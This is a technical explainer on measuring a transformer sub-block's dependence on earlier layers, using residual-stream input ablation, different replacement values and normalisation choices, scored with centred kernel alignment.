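# Measuring how much a transformer sub-block depends on earlier layers, using residual-stream ablation and centred kernel alignment

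## Transformer sub-blocks, the residual stream and what counts as dependence

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, often need to know how much one of these parts depends on the layers before it. One way to measure this is to remove the earlier layers' contribution, run the part again, and compare its activations (the vectors it computes) with the original ones.

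How much a sub-block depends on earlier layers affects whether anyone can study, replace or remove a layer by itself. If the MLP in layer 20 hardly uses what layer 12 supplied, a researcher can study that MLP without first working out layer 12, and an engineer can replace or delete layer 12 with less risk of disrupting the MLP. The existing evidence is mixed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites Lad and colleagues, who skipped layers and swapped neighbouring ones with little damage outside the first and last layers, and Gromov and colleagues, who deleted half of a network's layers with little loss on a broad knowledge test but a larger loss on mathematics. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the "induction circuit", in which a later layer depends on an earlier one.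 An attention head in an early layer passes information about each token to the next position, and a head in a later layer uses that information to continue a repeated sequence, so studying the later head alone would miss half of the mechanism.

### What a sub-block reads and writes

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Call it $r_l$ where it enters layer $l$. In the standard "pre-norm" design, which covers GPT-2 and the Llama and Qwen families, the layer computes

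$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(N(r_l))$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(N(r_l + a_l))$$

$$r_{l+1} = r_l + a_l + m_l$$

$N$ is a normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters the module. A module and its own $N$ form one sub-block, so a layer has two sub-blocks. These add the vectors $a_l$ and $m_l$ to the residual stream.

Three details of these parts matter later. The first concerns attention, which computes a set of weights over token positions and mixes together what it reads at each of them. An edit to the stream at one position therefore leaves untouched whatever the sub-block collects from the others. The MLP has no such reach: it projects the vector at one position into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function there and projects the result back. The last detail is the normalisation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size,

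$$N(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $G$ holds learned gains. Every coordinate of the input affects $\sigma$, and so affects how large all the other coordinates look to the module.

Some models depart from the equations above. Pythia-160M, a test case in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), is a parallel-attention model. Its MLP reads $r_l$ rather than $r_l + a_l$, so the same layer's attention write is not upstream of the MLP. Published equations can be misleading on this point, so it is safer to check the code. For example, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the MLP in the parallel form but later state that MLP layers follow attention layers in their model.

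### A sum whose terms are not independent

Applying the third equation repeatedly gives

$$r_l = r_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1} (a_k + m_k),$$

with $r_1$ the embedding. The stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier sub-blocks wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built an influential way of analysing transformers on this sum. They treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Since it has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two layers can write into separate subspaces and never interact. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights", which describe how far the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. (They set normalisation aside, on the ground that it is a fixed linear map up to a variable scaling.)

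Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove layer 3's contribution from layer 9's input by subtracting $a_3 + m_3$. But the embedding and the outputs of earlier sub-blocks make up a sub-block's entire input, so removing all of them leaves it nothing to process. The experimenter therefore has to choose which terms to remove and what values to replace them with.

Each write is a nonlinear function of the writes before it. Layer 2's attention write is $\mathrm{Attn}_2(N(r_1 + a_1 + m_1))$, so $a_1$ appears in the sum as its own term and, transformed, inside every later term. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer does not simply shift the later stream by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$, because every sub-block in between now computes something different. The note also argues that the additive form has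 little to do with residual connections, because a plain network without them is also a "sum" of its layers, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. That seems right as a point about what the architecture guarantees. Subtracting $a_1$ from a finished sum is still well defined, but it does not produce the stream that the model would have computed if layer 1's attention had written nothing.

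### Direct and total dependence

Those two vectors correspond to two kinds of dependence, and a toy network shows how much they can differ. The network processes a single token and has a stream of three numbers, three layers and, for now, no normalisation. The embedding is (2, 0, 0). Layer 1 reads the first number and writes twice its value into the second place. Layer 2 reads the second number, adds one, and writes the result into the third place. Layer 3 reads only the third number.

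| Run | Stream entering layer 3 | What layer 3 reads |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (2, 4, 5) | 5 |
| Layer 1's write removed from layer 3's input only | (2, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Layer 1's write deleted before layer 2 runs | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |

Layer 3 has no direct dependence on layer 1 because it reads nothing that layer 1 wrote. It still has a nonzero total dependence on layer 1, because layer 1 affects layer 2, which in turn affects layer 3.

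McGrath and colleagues give the general definitions, using the notation $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$ for forcing a variable $Z$ inside the network to the value $z'$. They measure effects on the model's output, but $Y$ can equally stand for a sub-block's activation. For an input $u$, with $M$ denoting everything else that lies between $Z$ and $Y$,

$$\text{total} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

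$$\text{direct} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

where $m(u)$ is the value $M$ had in the intact run. The total effect lets the change spread. The direct effect holds every intermediate at its old value, which is what happens when an experimenter edits only the input of one sub-block and lets the stream itself continue unchanged.

If RMSNorm is added before layer 3 and nothing else changes, the zero in the table becomes nonzero. In the intact run $\sigma$ is about 3.87, so layer 3 reads 5/3.87, or 1.29. Subtracting layer 1's write lowers $\sigma$ to about 3.11, so layer 3 reads 1.61, a quarter more, although it still does not read from the place where layer 1 wrote. To avoid this, McGrath and colleagues hold the denominator at its intact value when they compute direct effects on the output. Barez and colleagues describe attribution graphs that freeze both the denominators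 and the attention patterns. Whether to freeze the denominator depends on whether a change of scale should count as dependence.

Total dependence can be smaller than direct dependence, although it is larger in the toy network. McGrath and colleagues construct a case in which a downstream component is inactive while an upstream one works, but supplies the missing value when the upstream one fails, so the direct effect is large and the total effect is zero. They found partial compensation of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter language model, where changes in later layers restored roughly 70% of the lost effect on the predicted token after they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network.

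Chaining direct links together cannot establish total dependence either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. The toy network shows this too if layer 3 is changed to write 1 when the number it reads is positive and 0 otherwise. Deleting layer 2's write then changes layer 3's output, and deleting layer 1's write changes layer 2's output from 5 to 1. But 1 is still positive, so layer 3's output does not depend on layer 1.

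Csordás and colleagues measured both kinds of dependence in Llama 3.1 70B. To measure total dependence, they deleted everything a chosen layer wrote, reran the same prompt, and recorded the relative change in what each later layer wrote. Layers in the second half of the network had little influence on the computations after them, although the final prediction still depended on them. To measure direct dependence, they subtracted the chosen layer's contribution from a later layer's input without passing the change on. This picked out scattered pairs of layers, some of them far apart. The main runs used ten grade-school mathematics problems, and the plots report the maximum over tokens and prompts, so they are better for finding links than for estimating their typical strength.

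An experiment can also fall between the two. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies a small two-layer model that sorts sequences, and removes the first attention write from the stream immediately after the first MLP has read it. The second layer then receives $r_1 + m_1$ in place of $r_1 + a_1 + m_1$. Every later reader loses direct access to $a_1$ but still receives its effect on $m_1$, so the edit tests whether the MLP's output already carries the useful information from the attention write. The edit does not isolate any single reader, because the second MLP is also affected by changes in the second attention module's output.

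### Ablation and the two senses of "counterfactual"

Ablation means overwriting or removing part of a network's computation during a forward pass (one run of a text through the model), without changing the network's weights. It shows what a sub-block would have computed on the same text if that part's contribution had been missing.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, urge caution about claims of dependence. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to separate "Does changing A change B?" from the harder "For this input, would changing A have changed B?" They argue that ablations support claims of the first kind, averaged over a set of prompts, while claims of the second kind remain largely unverifiable. This looks too strict for a raw activation. McGrath and colleagues point out that experimenters know a network's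 causal structure completely and can read every variable in it, so they can compute the answer by rerunning the text with the edit. The caution applies fully when someone goes on to infer that the contribution plays the same role on other text, or that the ablation has found *the* mechanism.

"Counterfactual" also has a narrower use, in which it means another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a standard example of activation patching. One run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and another "The Colosseum is in". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Mueller considers this use of "counterfactual" too narrow, and applies the word to any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, including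 zeros and averages. The meaning of "activation patch" varies too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to mean swapping in a value from another input, and notes that several other authors also use it for ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the term in this broader sense.

Zeroing a component's write and replacing it with the write from another prompt can give different results, as Guo, Du and Chen (2026) showed in *Beyond Importance* by applying both edits to the same components of GPT-2 small. On factual questions, zeroing each write in turn ranked the first layer's MLP only ninth of the model's 24 sub-blocks. Swapping in that MLP's write from a different prompt disturbed the answer 2.3 times as much as zeroing it did. In one case the swap pushed the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to ninety-fifth. For a measure of dependence, the basic counterfactual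 is the ablated run, which uses the same text but removes the upstream contribution. The two senses of "counterfactual" overlap when the replacement value comes from another prompt.

### The measurement as a whole

The procedure runs the same text through the model twice and records one sub-block's activations at every token. The first run is intact, and the second, ablated run replaces the chosen upstream contribution in the sub-block's input with another value. The activations from each run form a matrix with one row per token. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then gives a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly the two matrices arrange the tokens relative to one another. A score near 1 means that the sub-block arranges the tokens in much the same way without the contribution, and a low score means that the arrangement has changed.

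Researchers usually use residual-stream ablation and centred kernel alignment (CKA) separately, and the combination has no agreed name or procedure. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It skips layers in seven families of protein language models to see what changes downstream, and shows CKA maps beside the results. But the maps compare different layers of the intact model, and the study presents them as a "non-interventional" complement to the skipping. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a causal analysis of a transformer with several parallel residual streams, uses CKA to compare the streams within a layer. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) applies CKA to attention and MLP outputs, with tokens as rows, to see whether separately trained models end up alike.

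The combined measurement keeps the weights and the text fixed and compares one sub-block with itself, with and without the ablation. Two layers of an intact model can be similar without one using the other, since both may simply carry the same embedding forward. Retraining a model without a connection answers a different question, because the weights can adapt to its absence.

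## Removing the upstream contribution from a sub-block's input

A sub-block's input is a sum, so the experimenter can keep the newest term and remove the rest. The MLP in layer $l$ reads $r_l + a_l$, so the experimenter keeps the attention write $a_l$ and removes $r_l$. Attention in layer $l$ reads $r_l$, so the experimenter keeps the preceding MLP's write $m_{l-1}$ and removes everything else. This measures how much a sub-block depends on earlier terms when it still has the output of the sub-block just before it. The first attention sub-block has only the embeddings upstream of it, so removing them removes its whole input.

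### The procedure

```
run the model on the text
store r_l, a_l and m_l for every layer l and every token

for each sub-block S under test:
    if S is the MLP in layer l:
        full = r_l + a_l      keep = a_l
    if S is attention in layer l, with l > 1:
        full = r_l            keep = m_(l-1)

    removed = full - keep
    ablated = keep + replacement value for removed

    Y[S]     = S(full)        # intact run, one row per token
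    Y_abl[S] = S(ablated)     # ablated run, same tokens in the same order

return Y, Y_abl
```

`S` includes the normalisation step, so normalisation acts on the edited sum. Nothing later in the network uses `Y_abl`, so the ablated run needs only one extra evaluation of each sub-block, and a single intact pass can be used for all of them.

For attention, the edit has to cover every token position. It can also be limited to the input used to compute the queries, keys or values. A head's queries and keys set its attention weights, which are then used to combine the values. Editing only the input to the values, for example, tests what information the head moves without changing its attention weights.

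The split does not fit parallel-attention models, where keeping $a_l$ would feed the MLP a vector it never normally receives. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which traces single predictions through 18 models, excludes the whole GPT-NeoX line, including Pythia, for this reason. In parallel-attention models, the most recent terms in either sub-block's input are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l-1$.

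### Input ablation and skip ablation

The pseudocode performs an input ablation, which changes the input to one sub-block and leaves the residual path intact. A skip ablation deletes the residual path. If the experimenter deletes the path around attention in layer $l$, the stream after attention becomes $a_l$ instead of $r_l + a_l$. The two methods compare as follows, where $\tilde m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(N(a_l))$.

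| | The MLP in layer $l$ reads | Layer $l+1$ receives |
|---|---|---|
| Intact run | $r_l + a_l$ | $r_l + a_l + m_l$ |
| Input ablation, zero replacement | $a_l$ | $r_l + a_l + m_l$ |
| Skip ablation | $a_l$ | $a_l + \tilde m_l$ |

The two edits give exactly the same activations at the MLP of layer $l$, and so the same CKA score, but their effects differ from the next layer onward. After a skip ablation, every later sub-block loses $r_l$ from its input and also receives an altered MLP write. A score measured at a later layer therefore mixes the direct effect of losing $r_l$ with the effects of the changes that loss causes in other sub-blocks. If the skip path is deleted in every layer at once, even the writes that are kept are computed from altered inputs.

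The same contrast appears in the literature on circuits, the small sub-networks that account for a particular behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish ablating a node, which changes a component's output for everything downstream, from ablating an edge, which changes it for only one chosen receiver. An input ablation cuts many edges into a single receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used an early form of this kind of edit, called "path patching". The experimenter runs the model with one head's output altered and the other heads frozen at their intact values, saves what reaches the receiver, and inserts that into a final run. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reduces the edit to a single subtraction and addition in a non-transformer that also has an additive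 stream, subtracting the sender's old write from the receiver's input and adding the new one.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that editing the input to a single component can distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also reads from A and boosts or cancels the signal.

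*Ablate and Rescue* is an example at the skip-ablation end. It uses a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams, sets two of them to zero at a given layer so that all later computation goes without them, and then restores one. On average, restoring one stream reversed between 58% and 84% of the resulting change in the model's output, depending on the pair and on which stream was restored. The two streams left intact still supply input to later layers. An ordinary transformer has only one stream, so deleting its residual path leaves just the most recent sub-block's output.

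### Removing everything upstream, or one layer's write

Removing a single layer's write tests dependence on that layer alone. To test whether the MLP in layer 20 uses layer 12's write, the experimenter subtracts only $a_{12} + m_{12}$ from the MLP's input. Csordás and colleagues measured direct dependence this way. Intermediate options include limiting each sub-block's input to the last $k$ writes. The reverse edit removes $a_l$ from the MLP's input and keeps $r_l$, which cuts the attention-to-MLP connection in a model such as GPT-2.

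Scores for single layers do not add up to the score for removing everything, partly because of the size of the edit. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, works out what happens to an MLP when something upstream of it goes missing. Write $g$ for the normalisation and the MLP together, $x$ for the intact input and $\eta$ for the vector subtracted from it. Then

$$g(x - \eta) - g(x) = -Dg(x)\,\eta - R, \qquad \|R\| \le \Lambda \|\eta\|^2,$$

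where $Dg(x)$ is the matrix of first derivatives at the intact input and $\Lambda$ bounds how sharply $g$ curves along the way. For a small $\eta$ the first term dominates, the response is close to linear, and the effects of separate small removals roughly add. The bound on the remainder grows with the square of the length. Removing a part of length 100 allows a remainder 400 times as large as removing a part of length 5, and at that size a linear forecast is worth very little.

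Redundancy can also hide a sub-block's dependence on earlier layers. If layers 5 and 9 both wrote the same fact, subtracting either one leaves the fact in the input, so both layers look unimportant until the experimenter removes them together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of redundancy in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object identification task, a prompt names two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. Removing the three attention heads that chiefly supply the name lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The backup heads respond when the main heads are removed, which cannot happen in an input ablation because the residual stream itself is unchanged. But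 if the input contains two copies of the same information, removing one can still have little effect while the other remains.

Depth also affects the score. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those layers the norm grows nearly fivefold, so a layer 5 write's share of the stream falls to about a fifth of its original value. A small score change after removing an early write may therefore show little more than that later writes outweigh it.

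### Why some input must still vary between tokens

Removing the whole input looks like the cleanest version of the experiment, but it gives no score at all. Suppose the input at every position $t$ becomes the same vector $c$, either zero or one fixed average. Normalisation acts on each position separately, so it returns the same vector $n = N(c)$ everywhere. (For $c = 0$ the formula for RMSNorm in the previous section would divide zero by zero, but real implementations add a small constant under the square root and return zero. GPT-2's version returns a learned bias.)

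An MLP then computes $\mathrm{MLP}(n)$ at every position. In an attention head with value matrix $W_V$ and weights $\alpha_{tj}$ from position $t$ to position $j$, the result is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{tj}\, W_V n = W_V n \sum_j \alpha_{tj} = W_V n,$$

because the weights sum to one. Position encodings that act on queries and keys can still change the weights, but every value is the same vector, so it makes no difference how the head mixes them. The ablated activation matrix therefore has identical rows. CKA begins by centring, which means subtracting each column's average over the tokens, and centring identical rows gives a matrix of zeros. That matrix enters both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so CKA is 0/0.

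CKA is undefined for the first attention sub-block under constant replacement and should be reported that way, but software may return a number anyway. Rounding error can leave tiny differences between rows, and because CKA ignores overall scale, it may return a plausible value computed entirely from those differences. Programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This turns the result into 0, which a reader would take to mean complete dependence.

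Using a separate average for each position avoids the 0/0 but doesn't help much, because the rows then differ only by position and the score measures how closely the intact activations track position in the text. Something similar happens in any attention design whose weights can sum to less than one, since the outputs are then copies of one vector scaled by different amounts.

Removing $r_l$ from the MLP's input tests only the MLP's direct dependence on earlier layers, because the attention write $a_l$ has to stay in that input and can carry upstream information. The intact run computes $a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(N(r_l))$ from the same $r_l$ that the experimenter then removes. Suppose layer 5 identified the subject of a sentence and layer 20's attention copied that information into $a_{20}$. The MLP in layer 20 would still receive it in the ablated run. A high score would then show that the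 MLP does not need to read layer 5's write directly, but the MLP could still depend completely on layer 5 through $a_{20}$.

Recomputing $a_l$ from the ablated stream as well does not fix this. If $r_l$ is the same vector everywhere, then $a_l$ is too, by the argument above, and the MLP's input is again constant. A sub-block depends completely on everything upstream by construction, because the text reaches it by no other route. We can measure only how much it depends on part of the upstream material, or how much it depends on upstream material through a particular route.

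### Replacement values

Subtracting the upstream contribution is equivalent to replacing it with zero. There are four common alternatives, and for CKA they differ most in what still varies from token to token.

| Replacement value | What stands in for the removed part | What still varies between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | The kept write |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set of texts | The kept write |
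| Resampled | Its value on an unrelated text | The kept write and unrelated material |
| Counterfactual prompt | Its value on a matched text with one detail changed | The kept write and whatever the two texts share |
| Optimised | A constant vector found by training | The kept write |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference average and a variation around it. Replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with the mean removes only the variation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) prefers the mean for its own ablations because it is more conservative. With mean replacement, the head still writes a constant vector but no longer carries any signal about the text. Later weights have adapted to that constant, so removing it can do harm unrelated to missing information. The average depends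 on the reference texts, which the same paper matches to the texts it measures the effect on.

Patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, measures a different quantity from ablation. Khemais shows that, in a model with a linear readout, ablating a component changes the readout by exactly the component's contribution on the given input, while patching changes it by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs. If a component contributes 10 on one prompt and 11 on another, zeroing it on the first removes 10, while patching in its output from the second changes the readout by 1. Neither change bounds the other. Guo and colleagues' comparison of zeroing and patching in GPT-2 small, described in the previous section, shows the difference in practice. When they used averages instead of zeros as a cross-check, the first layer's MLP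 ranked highest, as it had under patching. The gap between patching and ablation also kept its sign for the two components they focused on, though its size depended on the kind of ablation.

#### The case for an optimised constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that most replacement values delete information about the input, as intended, but may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". The model may then process the text as if it were some other text, or the inserted value may conflict with the information the remaining components carry and produce activations that never arose in training.

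Their remedy is to replace a component's value with the single constant $a^*$ that does least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ is the prediction with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. A constant contains no information about the input, so setting $A$ to one removes as much information as setting it to zero or the mean. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because some fixed value must do at least as well as the average over random ones. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond this minimum is spoofing. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

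They tested single attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the loss under the optimised constant was 11% of the loss under zero replacement, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under the mean. They interpret this to mean that about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from missing information. The optimised constant also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero.

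*Optimal ablation for interpretability* is now two years old, and its method has had some use. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains optimal-ablation vectors for up to 1,000 steps and uses them to search for circuits. Oskin's account from September 2026 still lists zero, mean and resampled values as the three standard choices.

Li and Janson minimise the loss on the model's predictions, whereas the measurement here compares the activations of one sub-block. An experimenter could instead train a constant to maximise the CKA score, which would give the most favourable estimate of how well the sub-block can work without the contribution. But the proof that some constant is always at least as good as a random replacement requires the loss to be an average over examples. CKA compares whole matrices, so the proof does not directly apply. The constant would also have to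 be trained on separate text from that used for the score.

#### How much the choice matters here

Oskin ran two versions of an experiment on a network with the GPT-2 small architecture. The first replaced the components that carried a prediction, which changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero as the replacement, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampling. The second kept those components and replaced everything else, and the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. Oskin explains the high figure with zero by noting that zeroing also deletes the many writes that push against the predicted token. That explanation is specific to predictions, but the choice of replacement probably still matters much more when keeping one write and replacing the rest of a sub-block's input than when subtracting one layer's write, because the replacement then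 makes up most of what the sub-block reads.

Resampling can give even a perfectly linear sub-block a low score. Replacing each token's upstream contribution with one from a different, unrelated text makes the rows of the ablated matrix differ mostly because of those texts, which add variation that the intact matrix lacks. Using one resampled vector for all tokens avoids this problem because the replacement is then constant, though still arbitrary.

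Counterfactual prompts need a partner text that matches token for token, because CKA compares the same rows in both matrices. This is easy for name-swapping templates but hard for ordinary prose. Counterfactual prompts also remove only what differs between the two texts, so they cannot show dependence on the upstream contribution as a whole. How much they disrupt the model depends on the partner text. Li and Janson's tests swapped the names for random others, and the effect was almost as mild as that of the optimised constant. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced neuron activations in Qwen2.5-32B, and there counterfactual prompts lowered accuracy more than the other two methods tried, zero and the mean. The alternative input in that study pointed towards the wrong answer, so the replacement pushed the model towards it.

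Replacing the upstream contribution with its mean is the most defensible choice for a first measurement. Only the kept write then varies between tokens, and the stream keeps its constant part, which later weights have adapted to. It is worth running the measurement with zero as well, because a result that holds under only one of the two replacements depends on the constant part. The write-up should state which replacement was used. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that studies often leave implicit. Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies, all of which differed from one another in at least one choice of method.

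### What normalisation does to the part that remains

Suppose that at some token the removed part has length 100, the kept part has length 5, and the two are at right angles. Normalisation rescales the whole input to a standard length. As a share of that length, the kept part goes from

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{100^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.05 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{5}{5} = 1$$

when zero replaces the removed part. The module receives the same kept write about twenty times larger than before. These figures are not far-fetched. For the stream of GPT-2 XL to grow by 4.5% in a layer, the lengths of that layer's two writes have to add up to at least 4.5% of the stream's length, so a write of 5 on a stream of 100 is small but possible.

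The effect compounds in attention because the score between two positions multiplies a query by a key, and both scale with the normalised input. The kept part's own contribution to the score therefore rises about 400-fold. After the softmax, which turns scores into weights, a head that used to spread its attention broadly may put nearly all of it on one position. Its output then changes a great deal, only partly because of the missing content.

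Even a small edit triggers this rescaling, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes as a zero-sum dynamic between components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* removed a single head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where that head had the most direct effect. The final normalisation amplified what remained on 91% of those tokens when the head's output was replaced with a resampled value, 99% when it was replaced with the mean and 100% when it was replaced with zero. The same study estimated that rescaling alone possibly accounts for 30% of self-repair. One head is only a small fraction of the stream, and the measurement here may remove almost all of it.

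Mean replacement reduces this problem. Suppose the removed part has length 100, made up of a constant component of length 80, which is the same for every token, and a varying component of length 60 at right angles to it. Replacing the removed part with its mean leaves the constant component in place. The kept part, of length 5, then has a share of $5/\sqrt{80^2 + 5^2}$, or about 0.06, compared with 0.05 in the intact run, so its share rises by about a quarter instead of twentyfold. In a real model, the benefit depends on how much of the stream is constant, which is easy to check beforehand. The first token of a text should stay out of the average because its residual-stream vector often has a very unusual length.

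#### Recomputing the scale or freezing it

The pseudocode recomputes the normalisation scale $\sigma$ from the ablated input. McGrath and colleagues instead froze $\sigma$ at the same token's value from the intact run, so that the kept part reaches the module at its original size. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, so freezing $\sigma$ there also requires deciding whether to freeze the mean. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion transformers, recomputes the mean and freezes only the scale.

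Freezing the normalization denominators can make a measured effect cleaner. Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by testing which heads matter more after the main ones are removed. When the denominators were recomputed after the removal, their score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Freezing the denominators at their values from the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their apparent growth in importance, while the average growth among the other heads fell below zero, so rescaling had been inflating the importance of heads that don't compensate for the removed ones.

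For the large removals considered here, freezing also causes problems because it shortens the module's input to a twentieth of the standard length. Apart from the learned gains, every input in training had that standard length. With the shorter input, attention scores shrink towards zero and the attention weights become nearly even. In an MLP, the nonlinear function operates close to zero, where it is almost linear, so the ablated run hardly exercises the MLP's nonlinear behaviour. A uniform change in the size of the output does not affect CKA, but these changes in how the module computes do.

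Freezing $\sigma$ also leaves some upstream information in the input, because the intact $\sigma$ varies between tokens and comes mostly from the removed part. If two tokens have identical kept writes of length 5 but removed parts of length 50 and 100, their frozen inputs differ by a factor of about two, entirely because of the removed parts. Dividing every token by the same average scale removes this difference. This approximation is reasonable in GPT-2. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the model's scale varies little between texts except at the first token and at end-of-text markers.

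That study broke the model beyond recovery when it froze the scale in every layer at once, so it disabled the normalisation layers step by step while training continued. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the removal up to GPT-2 XL. Such a model is useful for trying the measurement because removing an upstream contribution cannot rescale the rest of the input. However, its weights have changed, so its scores describe the retrained model and not the original GPT-2. Removing LayerNorm also did not make gradient-based estimates of patching effects, a related method, more accurate, though one might have expected it to.

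*AtP* (2024) studies freezing the denominators while computing gradients to approximate patching with less compute. It finds that freezing tends to help when the old and new vectors have similar lengths but point in quite different directions, and largely hurts when they are close together. Input ablation is a different operation because it runs the sub-block exactly, so there is no approximation error to reduce. Recomputing the denominators shows what the sub-block would do if the kept write were its whole input, while freezing them shows what the kept write contributes at its usual strength. The two results can differ a lot, and reporting both takes little extra work.

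### Inputs unlike those seen in training

A sub-block's weights are fitted to the inputs it received in training. Removing the upstream contribution can produce a very different input, so the sub-block's output may change for reasons unrelated to the missing information. A small example shows that this can affect the CKA score.

Suppose a unit reads only the kept part of the input, a single number $k$. Normalisation rescales the input to length 1, and the unit then computes $\tanh(10\hat k)$, where $\hat k$ is the normalised value of $k$ and $\tanh$ flattens out at −1 and 1. Four tokens have $k$ equal to −5, −1, 1 and 5, and the removed part has length 100 for each.

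| $k$ | Intact run | Ablated, scale recomputed | Ablated, scale frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.46 | −1.00 | −0.46 |
| −1 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

In the intact run, the unit's output is different for each of the four tokens. After the removal, with the scale recomputed, every normalised value is −1 or 1, so the unit saturates and its output reflects only the sign. With one number per token, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns, which is about 0.71 with the scale recomputed and exactly 1 with the scale frozen. The unit needed no information from the removed part, which only kept the normalised values small in the intact run. Any other vector of the same length would have had the same effect.

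Freezing fixes this example but not every case, since an input can have the usual length and still point in an unusual direction. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that random vectors, rescaled to the standard length, activated about four times as many hidden units in GPT-2 XL's MLPs as real inputs did. Real residual-stream vectors drawn at random from other positions did not have this effect, which supports taking replacement values from real activations.

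Combining parts of natural activations can produce an activation outside the natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for edits that copy some coordinates of one activation into another. In the simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at its top gives a point at distance $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. An ablated input similarly combines a kept write from one text with either an average or the removed part's counterpart from another text, and the two may never occur together. Grant and colleagues also examined three widely used interventions and found that each moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

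They add that such a shift is sometimes harmless, as when it lies in directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero. It does damage when it activates pathways that natural inputs do not, and the output alone may not reveal which has happened. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies a pretrained model by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The experimenters therefore know which interventions activate these pathways and can score detection methods against that knowledge. The paper also cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the intact activation and its replacement.

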